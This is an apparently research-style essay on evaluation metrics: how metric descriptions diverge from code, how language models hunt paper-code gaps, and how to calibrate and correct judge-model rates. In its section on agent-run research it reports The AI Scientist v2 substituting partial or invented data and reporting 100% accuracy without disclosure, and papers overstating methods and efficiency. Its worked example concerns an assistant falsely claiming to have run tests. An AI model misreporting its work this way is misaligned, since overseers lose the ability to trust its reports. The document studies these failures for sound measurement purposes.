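It seems better to keep the rates separate and name each after what it counts, such as "mentions the hint" and "gives the hint as a reason". The evaluator can choose the main figure in advance, based on how it will be used. Counting mentions is enough for a monitor that only has to detect outside influence, but someone who wants to know whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones needs the stricter rate. Similarly, the best of 50 attempts is a sensible measure for a service that allows unlimited retries,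 while a single attempt is more suitable where one failure gets a user blocked. METR's post comes close to this approach. It gives the standard figure first, shows how two other rules would change it, and warns against relying on any of the three.

This makes the results somewhat less simple for readers, and a company can still quote whichever rate suits it. It also works only for rules that the evaluator thought of. Publishing the label for every case, as Young did, lets others compare methods case by case, and publishing the models' full outputs lets them apply their own rules. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study of repeated attempts because the existing logs were not detailed enough for a recount.

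## Whether a metric's description matches its code

Few readers recompute a metric, even when the labels and outputs are public. They read a line such as "we report macro F1" and compare the number beside it with numbers from other papers. For many papers, this short description is all that is available. If the script that produced the number doesn't match the description, the comparison goes wrong without any visible sign. One example is the Apollo probe's 96%, where the threshold didn't match its description.

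Gaps can arise in several ways. Suppose a laboratory describes its metric as "the share of 200 harmful prompts that the model refused":

- The script uses a different formula. It averages a judge's confidence that each reply is a refusal. If the judge is 60% confident about every reply, the script reports 60%, while counting the replies that the judge considers refusals gives 100%.
- The script aggregates differently. The model refuses 162 of 180 prompts about weapons and 8 of 20 about fraud. Pooling all the prompts gives 85%, but averaging the two topics (90% and 40%) gives 65%.
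- The script has an undocumented filter or default. It skips empty replies. If the model refuses 150 prompts and returns nothing for 20, the rate is 83% with the filter and 75% without it.
- The released code differs from the code that the laboratory ran. Someone rewrote the judge's prompt while tidying up for publication, so anyone who reruns the script gets another number and can't tell why.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, describe similar gaps from their experience in computer vision. Some researchers combine several models or average predictions over altered copies of each image to raise their benchmark scores, but barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the public code. They have also seen researchers exclude difficult samples. They give no figures for how often this happens.

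### BLEU, ROUGE and macro F1

Machine translation had this problem long before language models became chatbots. Its dominant metric, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. The score depends on what counts as a word. If the reference is "a well-known author" and the translation is "a well-known writer", a program that keeps hyphenated words whole finds that two of the translation's three words match, while one that splits "well-known" into "well", "-" and "known" finds four matches out of five.

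Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that BLEU scores differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations, enough to hide a modest improvement or produce a false one. The main cause was variation in how researchers split and normalized the reference text, and papers often omitted these settings or buried them. Post's tool, SacreBLEU, removes this choice by applying the scheme of the field's annual conference and not accepting references that users have processed themselves.

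ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, had faulty software as well as unreported settings. Grusky (2023) reviewed over two thousand publications that used it and found that most of the reported scores could not be reproduced because the papers omitted critical settings. Thousands of papers relied on nonstandard packages whose defects produce provably incorrect scores. Grusky could not estimate the overall effect because authors rarely cite the package they used, and readers cannot distinguish correct scores from incorrect ones without that information.

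With macro F1, the code can be free of bugs and the name still ambiguous. A classifier's precision for a class is the share of the items it assigns to that class that really belong there. Recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

"Macro" means that every class has equal weight, however many items it contains. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found that researchers calculate macro F1 in two ways. Some compute F1 for each class and average the results. Others average precision and recall over the classes, then compute one F1 from those averages.

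Suppose 1,100 replies consist of 1,000 refusals and 100 answers. A classifier recognises 100 of the refusals and labels everything else an answer. For refusals, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. For answers, its precision is 0.1 (100 of 1,000) and its recall is 1.0. F1 is 0.18 for each class, so the averaged F1 is 0.18. But average precision and average recall are both 0.55, so the F1 calculated from those averages is 0.55.

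A coin flip on the same replies makes the problem worse:

| | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| A coin flip | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The classifier scores slightly better than a coin flip under one formula and much worse under the other. Opitz and Burst prove that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and confirm that the formulas can rank classifiers differently.

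Neither formula is a mistake. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that explicitly use the F1 of averages, and compares its properties with those of the average of F1 scores, which has the same name. The F1 of averages has a fixed baseline, since a classifier whose guesses don't depend on the items has an expected score of one divided by the number of classes. But it is harder to interpret, because it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class and can't be split into a score per class.

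A written formula can also be wrong. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an introductory overview, defines macro F1 in words as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The formula printed below this definition is something else:

$$2\cdot\frac{P\cdot R}{P^{-1}+R^{-1}}$$

A programmer who copied it would get 0.17 for the classifier above, instead of the 0.55 given by the definition in words. A perfect classifier still scores 1, so a check on perfect predictions would not reveal the error.

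### The same function name in different libraries

Many researchers call a library function instead of writing the formula themselves. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (Salmanpour, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared 88 libraries, packages and functions in Python, R and Matlab, covering about 60 metrics. In a test of predictions about cancer patients' survival, most implementations returned an F1 of 0.07, but the R packages Caret and Yardstick returned 0.81, and the Python library PyCM gave an average of 0.44.

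All three F1 scores are correct. Most components calculated F1 for the class labelled 1, the R packages calculated it for class 0, and PyCM averaged the two. Salmanpour and colleagues call this a "reporting difference", as opposed to an "implementation difference", where the calculation itself varies. Users can remove a reporting difference by setting the option explicitly.

Some of the implementation differences that Salmanpour and colleagues report have more ordinary explanations. They list the permutation test because three components returned p-values of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, but this test shuffles the data at random, so small differences are normal. For a t-test, one component returned a p-value of 1.51, which is impossible for a probability. The others returned 0.49, and 2 − 0.49 = 1.51, so that component probably used the wrong tail of the distribution. Salmanpour and colleagues didn't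 check which components were right, and their results apply only to the versions they ran.

The comparison first appeared in 2024. *IEEE Access* accepted a version in 2025 with a narrower title that refers to medical imaging, the source of most of the data. Salmanpour and colleagues planned to build a validated library of their own. It has become harder to check which function a paper used. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the leading machine learning and computer vision conferences they examined, after several years of growth.

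### Searching for gaps with language models

Checking a whole repository against its paper takes a person hours, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 635 discrepancies between papers and code, 92 of them real and 543 synthetic.

The real discrepancies between papers and code came from problems reported on GitHub, a site for publishing code, and from papers by people who had tried to reproduce someone else's work. The researchers collected 10,636 GitHub reports about 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. GPT-5 extracted another 132 candidates from 171 reproduction papers, and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked all 124 against the original papers and code, and the researchers resolved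 disagreements by hand. This left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers. GPT-5 created the synthetic discrepancies by altering the code of 204 other projects.

They define a discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method in the paper and the one in the code. The code may do something different, contain an important step that the paper omits, or lack a step that the paper describes. They exclude bugs, trivial engineering details, and default settings that differ from the paper if the user can change them to match.

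These exclusions are sensible for a study of scientific methods, but they leave out some of the gaps that matter for metrics. A defect in a ROUGE package would be excluded as a bug. A library that reports class 0 by default would be excluded if an option switches it to class 1, even though the default changed F1 from 0.07 to 0.81. Evaluation is only one of the benchmark's six categories, and algorithms and loss functions (the quantities that training minimizes) make up about half of the real cases. The results therefore show how well models find gaps in research code generally, and may not carry over to metrics.

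Of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best, each finding 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had written them itself. Models had the most trouble with steps that appear only in the code. A model can search the code for a step the paper describes, but to find a step the paper omits, it has to decide which of thousands of undocumented lines deserved a mention. An undocumented filter in an evaluation script is an omission of this kind.

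Models may have found some of the discrepancies by recalling the papers from training. Without the paper, they still found about half as many of the real discrepancies as with it, though a summary in the repository could also explain this. Most of the leading models also did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely too recent to be in their training data.

The 46.7% measures only missed discrepancies. To measure false alarms, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 reports, covering 20 papers, that matched no known discrepancy. They found that 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports were correct, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 and 67.0% for GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They then added the important correct ones to the known cases, for a pool of 129 discrepancies. GPT-OSS found the most, at 55.8% of the pool. Its share of all discrepancies is probably lower, because the pool leaves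 out any that every model and every earlier reader missed.

### Looking from the code's side as well

Models usually start from the paper and search the code for each claim, so *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also searches in the opposite direction. One group of agents extracts claims from the paper and looks for the matching code, while another extracts notable steps from the code and looks for them in the paper.

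A simple version of this method found more gaps but raised many more false alarms, for two reasons that would trouble a human reviewer too. A paper may describe a step so loosely that several implementations fit, and an agent that assumes one of them reports the others as errors. Agents also report trivial code that no paper would mention. Dude therefore has the paper agents clarify, for up to two rounds, any description that the code agents have read too much into. It also filters out code that has little to do with the paper's contribution.

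The table shows missed gaps and false alarms separately. The upper three rows cover Baumgärtner and Gurevych's pool of 129 discrepancies, and the lower three cover their 92 real cases. The counts in the lower rows were calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Known gaps that it missed | Reports that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 5.4% (3 of 56) |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 12.0% (9 of 75) |
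| GPT-OSS 20B | 44.2% | 30.1% (31 of 103) |
| GPT-5.4, single agent | 41.3% (38 of 92) | 8.5% (5 of 59) |
| GPT-5.4, simple two-sided version | 25.0% (23 of 92) | 25.8% (24 of 93) |
| GPT-5.4, Dude | 19.6% (18 of 92) | 6.3% (5 of 79) |

Dude missed about half as many gaps as the single agent and raised the same number of false alarms. When Liu and colleagues removed the filter, the share of false alarms rose to 25.7%, and the system found only one more gap. They counted only invalid or trivial reports as false alarms and excluded valid reports of gaps outside the 92 from the calculation. They used different judges for the upper and lower halves of the table to decide whether a report matched a known gap, so comparisons between the halves are only approximate.

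Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones on 20 recent conference papers. Nobody knows how many gaps those papers contain, so the result is little help in estimating how many Dude missed.

A false alarm wastes the time a reviewer spends looking at the code. A missed gap may do more harm, because the reader trusts a supposedly checked description. Even if Dude misses only one gap in five on other papers, a clean report is weak evidence that a metric's description is right.

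Liu and colleagues' own paper reports inconsistent F1 scores. A table of mixed model pairings gives Dude an F1 of 0.9367 with GPT-5.4 and 0.9324 with DeepSeek V4, but the main results list those values as precision and give F1 as 0.8655 and 0.8313. The table of pairings apparently labels precision as F1. A system that only compares a paper with its code could easily miss such an error, since the code may be correct.

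### Causes of gaps in bioinformatics software

*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why papers and code diverge in a different field, software for biological data. Its benchmark, BioCon, pairs sentences from papers with functions from the code of 48 projects. The 1,130 consistent pairs are those in which three experts agreed that the function implements the sentence. The 5,650 inconsistent pairs combine the same sentences with functions that do something else, from the same project or another.

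BioCon's inconsistent examples contain no real discrepancies, so a classifier trained on it learns to tell whether a function belongs to a sentence. That is easier than noticing that the right function averages over the wrong unit. The best of five classifiers reached an accuracy of 89.5%, but labelling every pair inconsistent would give 83.3%. Xu and colleagues also report a macro F1 of 0.77, but they don't specify in their description of the metrics which of the two macro F1 formulas they used.

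Xu and colleagues then applied the classifier to 44 recent projects from three journals. For each sentence about methods, the classifier looked for a function that implements what the sentence describes, and for 22.4% of sentences on average it found none. They consider this a conservative estimate, partly because they had to leave out five projects whose code was no longer online. But when they checked ten projects by hand, the classifier was right about only 78.6% of sentences on average, and about half in one project. Its error rate is about as large as the 22.4% estimate, so the estimate could be much too high or much too low.

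The classifier wrongly reported a mismatch for a paper that described calculating metrics from a confusion matrix (a table of correct and incorrect labels). The code did calculate them this way, but in a script outside any function, and the classifier looked only at functions. In another project, the classifier missed a real mismatch, where the paper specified a learning rate and a form of regularization that the code didn't contain.

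Xu and colleagues assigned each real inconsistency in the ten projects to its most likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share of inconsistent sentences |
|---|---|
| The authors considered the detail inessential and didn't release it | 55% |
| Something went wrong during development or release | 26.67% |
| The code depended on servers or other software outside the repository | 18.33% |

The percentages would fit a total of 60 sentences, which is a small sample for figures with two decimals. The original authors confirmed some of the causes but not the percentages. In one project, the paper described training with two loss terms, but the public code contained only one. Its authors confirmed that they had uploaded an earlier version by mistake. In another project, the researchers explained that a missing filter had run on a server and was never added to the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt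 either method from the released code alone would have unknowingly built a different one.

### Metrics that AI agents choose for themselves

When an AI agent does the research, it may plan the evaluation, write the code and describe it in a paper, and there may be no human author who knows what the code does. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes, with two equally valid metrics. One metric gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. They corrupted some of the test labels to make one metric or the other come out lower, and varied which metric the instructions listed first.

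Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order. When the shape metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where the corrupted labels lowered its score. When the colour metric came first, the system reported both in 17 runs and only the shape metric in three. A system choosing flattering results would have reported whichever metric came out higher. Luo and colleagues conclude that the choice was arbitrary, with no sign of deliberate misuse.

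The AI Scientist v2 often ignored the instructions. Going by the published percentages, it reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs. It instead used F1, a measure of its own, or training loss, which doesn't measure performance on the test set.

Both systems also changed the test data. To look for leaks of test data into training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits legitimate accuracy to roughly 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. In these and a few other runs, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. It had not trained on the test set. The substitution was detectable because the scores exceeded the limit set by the flipped labels, but few real benchmarks have such a limit.

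These gaps are very hard to detect from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research projects misused metrics. Half of the projects did, in some cases because the researchers had planted the flaw. The model was right 49.0% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 73.5% when it was also given the logs and code. It then caught 76% of the flawed projects but also wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones.

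The tests covered two systems from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which is far behind current models. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses similar cases, but they come from an earlier evaluation of The AI Scientist. In one, the system planned to test a method with cross-validation, which divides the data into $k$ parts and tests on each in turn. It planned to use several values of $k$, but after revisions the code in effect used only one, while the system's paper still described several. In another, the aim was to reduce the computation needed for training. Computation increased, but so did accuracy, and the system's paper presented this as improved efficiency.

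Rasheed and colleagues blame the way such agents store their instructions. The plan exists only as text in a long context, and the agent no longer attends to the original requirement by the time it rewrites its code. This explanation is plausible, but these two cases can't confirm it, and human researchers also forget to update a methods section after changing their code.

### What a checkable description contains

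A description is checkable if a stranger could write the code from it and get the same number. For the classifier of refusals and answers, it would need to contain:

- The formula. "Macro F1" is not enough. "F1 for each class, then the unweighted mean over the classes" is.
- The unit of aggregation. The evaluator may count single replies, whole conversations or prompts with several attempts each, and may pool topics or average over them.
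- The treatment of missing and unparsable outputs. Suppose that a judge labels 150 of 200 replies refusals and 40 answers, and returns something unreadable for the other ten. The refusal rate is 75% if those ten count as answers, 79% if the evaluator drops them and 80% if they count as refusals. Empty classes also need a rule. If two classes have an F1 of 0.9 and a third has neither cases nor predictions, the mean is 0.6, 0.9 or 0.93, depending on whether the empty class scores 0, drops out or scores 1.
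- The version of the evaluation code, of the libraries it calls and of any judge model, along with every option that differs from the default.
- A few inputs with their expected outputs, in a form that a computer can run as tests.

Test inputs should give different scores under different plausible readings of the description. Perfect predictions give a macro F1 of 1 under both formulas and under the misprinted one. The two proper formulas also give the same score when a classifier's precision equals its recall for every class. The lopsided set of 1,100 replies is a better test. The expected output is 0.182, and code that returns 0.550 or 0.166 has implemented something else. The output needs three decimals here, because the difference between 0.18 and 0.17 could be mistaken for rounding.

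Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their models' saved outputs with the evaluation code, so that a reviewer can recalculate the published number without running the model. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two examples. A short script took them about five minutes on average, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. The check can't detect forged outputs, but it would catch a number that the released evaluation code doesn't produce.

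Some programmers would object that a written description duplicates the code, which is the true specification. The code produced the score, determines the result in every case the description leaves vague, and can't go out of date the way a methods section can. They are right about how a particular score came about, provided that the authors released the code they ran and recorded the library versions.

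Code alone doesn't show what its author meant to calculate. Taking a percentile over pooled token scores is an ordinary operation, and Cooney and colleagues could identify it as a discrepancy in the Apollo probe only because the paper described a different threshold. If the code were the whole specification, a defective ROUGE package would be correct by definition. The description can also be wrong, as with the misprinted formula, and noticing that requires comparing it with the code.

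Evaluators should work out the expected outputs for a metric's tests by hand or with independent software. If they copy those outputs from the metric's own script, the tests will pass even if the script is wrong. These tests check whether the code computes the intended formula. To learn whether that formula tracks refusal or lying, evaluators also need replies whose correct labels are already known.

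## Checking a metric against cases whose answer is known

An evaluator can test a metric by running it on examples whose correct labels come from somewhere other than the metric itself. This is a calibration check. (Some papers also use "calibration" for setting a probe's threshold, which is a different operation.)

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often its coding assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran. A judge model reads each session and flags such claims. In the laboratory's own sandbox, a log records every program that runs, so the laboratory can check the claims without the judge. The laboratory wants to use the judge on customers' sessions, which have no such log.

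### The procedure

1. Write down the expected results and the pass marks before running anything. The laboratory decides that the judge must flag at least 38 of 50 false claims, at most 2 of 100 ordinary honest reports and at most 5 of 50 near misses.
2. Run cases that must score high. In these sandbox sessions, the log shows no test run and the assistant reports that all tests pass. Some reports should use unusual wording, such as "everything's green", because a metric that depends on familiar phrases will miss them.
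3. Run cases that must score low. Here the tests ran and the assistant described the result correctly.
4. Run near misses, which share surface features with the real thing. "The tests should pass now" and "I couldn't run the tests, but you said they pass" both mention passing tests, but neither claims that the assistant ran them. The conflict datasets for deception probes had the same purpose.
5. Run mixtures with a known share of positives, which test the whole pipeline, including the code that counts.
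6. Compute sensitivity and specificity, and compare them with the pass marks.

The judge produces these results:

| Known cases | Number | Flagged | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 50 | 40 | at least 38 |
| Ordinary honest reports | 100 | 1 | at most 2 |
| Near misses | 50 | 13 | at most 5 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.80. Its specificity is 0.99 on ordinary reports and 0.74 on near misses, so it fails. If the laboratory had not written down its pass mark beforehand, it might have persuaded itself that 13 false positives out of 50 were acceptable for such difficult cases. It can now rewrite the judge's prompt and test it on fresh cases, since a prompt tuned on these 50 near misses would probably do better on them than on others. Or it can stop using the judge to flag individual sessions and use it only to estimate an overall rate, corrected for the judge's errors.

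The specificity for that correction depends on how common near misses are in real use. If they make up 16% of honest sessions, the judge flags 0.16 × 26% + 0.84 × 1% = 5% of honest sessions, so specificity is 0.95. In a mixture of 20 false claims and 480 honest sessions with the same share of near misses, the judge should flag about 16 false claims and 24 honest sessions, for a reading of 8%. A very different reading would suggest a fault that can't be found by testing the groups separately. For example, a script that always flags the highest-scoring 5% of sessions would give a reading of 5% on every mixture.

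Norman and colleagues wrote down seven predictions before they ran the newest models in their study of 21 judges. They expected three reasoning models to have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They also expected kappa on MT-Bench to vary by at most 5 points across judges, but it varied by 13.5. If the paper didn't list the predictions, readers couldn't tell that these two had failed.

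Their test for position bias needs no human labels. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignores position must pick the answer shown first exactly 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2.

### Correcting an observed rate

Once the evaluator knows a metric's error rates, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $r$ the observed rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. In these symbols, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the rate that an imperfect judge reports on average is

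$$r = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$r = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$$

and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

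Suppose that the assistant makes false claims in 4% of sessions, and that the laboratory replaces its judge with one that is more cautious:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| False claims flagged, as a share of all sessions | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Honest sessions flagged, as a share of all sessions | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed rate | 8.0% | 3.4% |
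| Corrected rate | 4% | 4% |

The observed rate more than halves, although the assistant's behavior has not changed. The formula gives 4% for both judges: (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 for the old one and (0.0336 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.59 for the new one.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overestimates the true rate when that rate is below $(1 - Sp)/(2 - Se - Sp)$ and underestimates it when it is above. This break-even point is 20% for the old judge and 2.4% for the new one, so at a true rate of 4%, the old judge's estimate is too high and the new judge's is too low.

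Judge errors also make real changes look smaller. If false claims rose from 4% to 8% of sessions, the rate measured by the old judge would rise only from 8% to 11%. The correction recovers the full difference, but it doesn't show which flagged sessions are honest. When the true rate is 4%, 60% of the sessions the old judge flags are honest.

The corrected rate depends heavily on which honest controls the laboratory uses to measure specificity. With only ordinary honest reports, specificity is 0.99 and the correction would raise the old judge's 8% to 8.9%. With all 150 honest controls, of which the judge flagged 14, specificity would be 0.907 and the corrected rate would be −1.9%, which is impossible. The pooled set contains far too many near misses. Near misses are useful for finding the judge's weaknesses, but the specificity used in the correction should come from honest sessions in their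 natural proportions.

### How many cases are enough

A metric that detects 40 of 50 known positives has an estimated sensitivity of 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. If its true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false positives in $n$ known negatives is $(1 - f)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$, so even a metric with no false positives in the check could have a true rate of roughly $3/n$.

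| Known cases of one kind | Sensitivity, if the metric catches 80% | Highest plausible false positive rate after no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 1.5% |
| 800 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.4% |

For a rare behaviour, 50 clean controls are too few. At a false positive rate of 6%, the judge would flag 5.8% of all sessions by mistake, more than the 3.2% it flags correctly. The cases must also be independent. Fifty sessions made from one template with different file names may be little more informative than one.

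A corrected rate inherits all this uncertainty. With $n$ cases in the evaluation, $m_1$ known positives and $m_0$ known negatives, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Suppose the old judge flags 8% of 1,000 sessions, and the laboratory measured its error rates on 50 false claims and 200 typical honest sessions. Without the paper's small-sample adjustments, the corrected rate is 4%, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. The interval around the raw rate is much narrower, from 6.3% to 9.7%, but does not contain the true rate.

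The formula also shows which labels to collect. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds little to the interval's width here, because its term is multiplied by $\theta^2$, or 0.0016. Labeling ten times as many honest sessions would narrow the interval to between 1.4% and 6.6%, while ten times as many false claims would barely change its width. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot, for example ten cases of each kind, and then using the observed rate and the two error rates to decide how to split the remaining labels. With the old judge's numbers, their rule gives nearly six honest sessions per false claim.

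In 10,000 simulated evaluations per setting, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost always missed it. The paper also tests the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as known cases. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The paper estimates that an interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 known cases. That estimate comes from a favourable case, because the corrected rate is exactly zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero.

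A laboratory might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If it labelled 250 randomly chosen sessions by hand, as many as in the example above, and found false claims in 4% of them, the interval would run from about 2% to 7%, which is narrower than the judge-based one. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than using the human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Labelling known cases also takes less work per evaluation if the evaluator can reuse them, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

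*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 classify whether two points from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs whose answer was known, the model classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. To compute uncertainty intervals, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent, and redrew the error rates each time. Redrawing the rates matters because three false alarms in 94 cases are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, which would produce between about 700 and 6,000 false alarms if nearly all of the pairs were dissimilar. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same across all the pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

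### When the correction makes things worse

The formula divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, known as Youden's J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which derives the same estimator, requires J to be nonzero. When J is zero, the metric flags real cases and non-cases equally often, so its readings contain no information about the true rate. When J is close to zero, the corrected rate is very sensitive to small changes in the reading. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.75, for example, J is 0.05, and a one-point change in the reading moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

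The formula also fails when the error rates on the real data differ from those on the known cases. Suppose the laboratory tests a second assistant that also makes false claims in 4% of sessions but says "the tests should pass" more often, which lowers the old judge's specificity to 0.90. The reading is 12.8%, and correcting it with the first assistant's error rates gives 10.4%. The raw readings made the second assistant look 4.8 points worse than the first, and the correction widens this false difference to 6.4 points.

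Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison on real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. The table shows how far Gemma appears to be ahead, in percentage points, when Mistral Large is the judge:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
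|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma is the better model in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction more than doubles the error. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the interval includes zero. Using separate error rates for each model removes the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

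These numbers would have given an evaluator reason to doubt the correction in biology. The mathematics result is more worrying. The judge's J was moderate for both models (0.40 and 0.52) and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that doesn't exist. Fiedler therefore treats a low J, or a difference in J between models, as a warning sign, but good results on both don't establish that the correction is safe.

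PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from hand-labelled answers by the model under test. It subtracts the judge's average on those answers from its average on all answers, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds the result to the true average on the labelled answers. The weight approaches zero for a poor judge, so the method relies mostly on the human labels and doesn't divide by a tiny number. In biology, it got the direction right but exaggerated the lead.

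Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula and criticise this family of methods. They show that the estimates become biased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, whereas the older formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates don't change. Fiedler presents evidence that these rates often do change between models. The choice depends on where the known cases come from. PPI++ works well with a random sample of the model's own outputs, labelled by hand, but is unsuitable for a planted set in which half the sessions contain false claims if only 4% of real sessions do.

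Fiedler asks evaluators to report whether a score is corrected, where the known cases came from, the judge's error rates for each model, and what the intervals cover. If the error rates look bad, he wants them to weaken the claim instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

### A harmless control group

In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) measured how often language models silently change what a program does when they update it from Python 2 to Python 3. The researchers call such a change "drift", which is unrelated to drift in metrics. Eleven models each rewrote 60 short programs under three prompts, and the researchers ran the rewritten programs and compared their outputs with those of the originals.

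Twenty of the programs were traps, where an obvious rewrite changes the result. Another twenty were controls, such as a function that returns `a+b`, which run identically in both versions. A model that leaves them unchanged scores zero, so the controls show how much drift the pipeline reports when there is no reason for any.

With a simple parser, the software counted about 23% of the control group's 660 harmless rewrites as drift. The parser expected either bare code or code between the usual formatting markers, so it failed when models added sentences like "Here is the Python 3 version", as many did. The software counted each failure as a change in the program's behaviour. A better parser reduced the rate to 7.0%, so roughly 100 of the rewrites had looked like drift only because of the parser.

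The remaining 7.0% averages very different models. Going by the published percentages, two of the eleven models produced 40 of the 46 remaining cases, and six produced none. Reddy and colleagues interpret the control rate as the rate at which models make unnecessary changes. That may be right, but the failures are so concentrated that those 40 outputs are worth reading to rule out another formatting problem.

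The control group also changes the ranking. M5 had the highest drift rate on the traps, at 65.0%, but its control rate was 38.3%. Reddy and colleagues subtract the control rate and report an excess of 26.7 points, less than for six of the other models. If the control rate reflects measurement error, subtraction overcorrects, because some of the falsely flagged programs would have drifted anyway. With a specificity of 0.617 and perfect sensitivity, the correction formula gives a drift rate of 0.267 / 0.617, or 43%. If the 38.3% is real behaviour, M5 rewrites too much and no correction is needed.

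The main result also depended on the researchers' choice to count two outputs as equal only if both value and type matched. Under Python's looser comparison, which treats the integer 2 and the decimal number 2.0 as equal, drift on the traps fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%. Their example is 5/2, which gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, but the looser comparison also counts those outputs as different. The 13-point difference must come from divisions without a remainder, such as 4/2, which gives 2 in one version and 2.0 in the other.

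The harmless programs can't reveal this problem because their outputs match under either comparison. A case that must score high would reveal it, but only if someone has first decided whether turning 2 into 2.0 is a change in behaviour. Reddy and colleagues argue that it is, because a program that uses the number as a position in a list will then fail. The looser comparison may be good enough for someone who only prints the result on an invoice.

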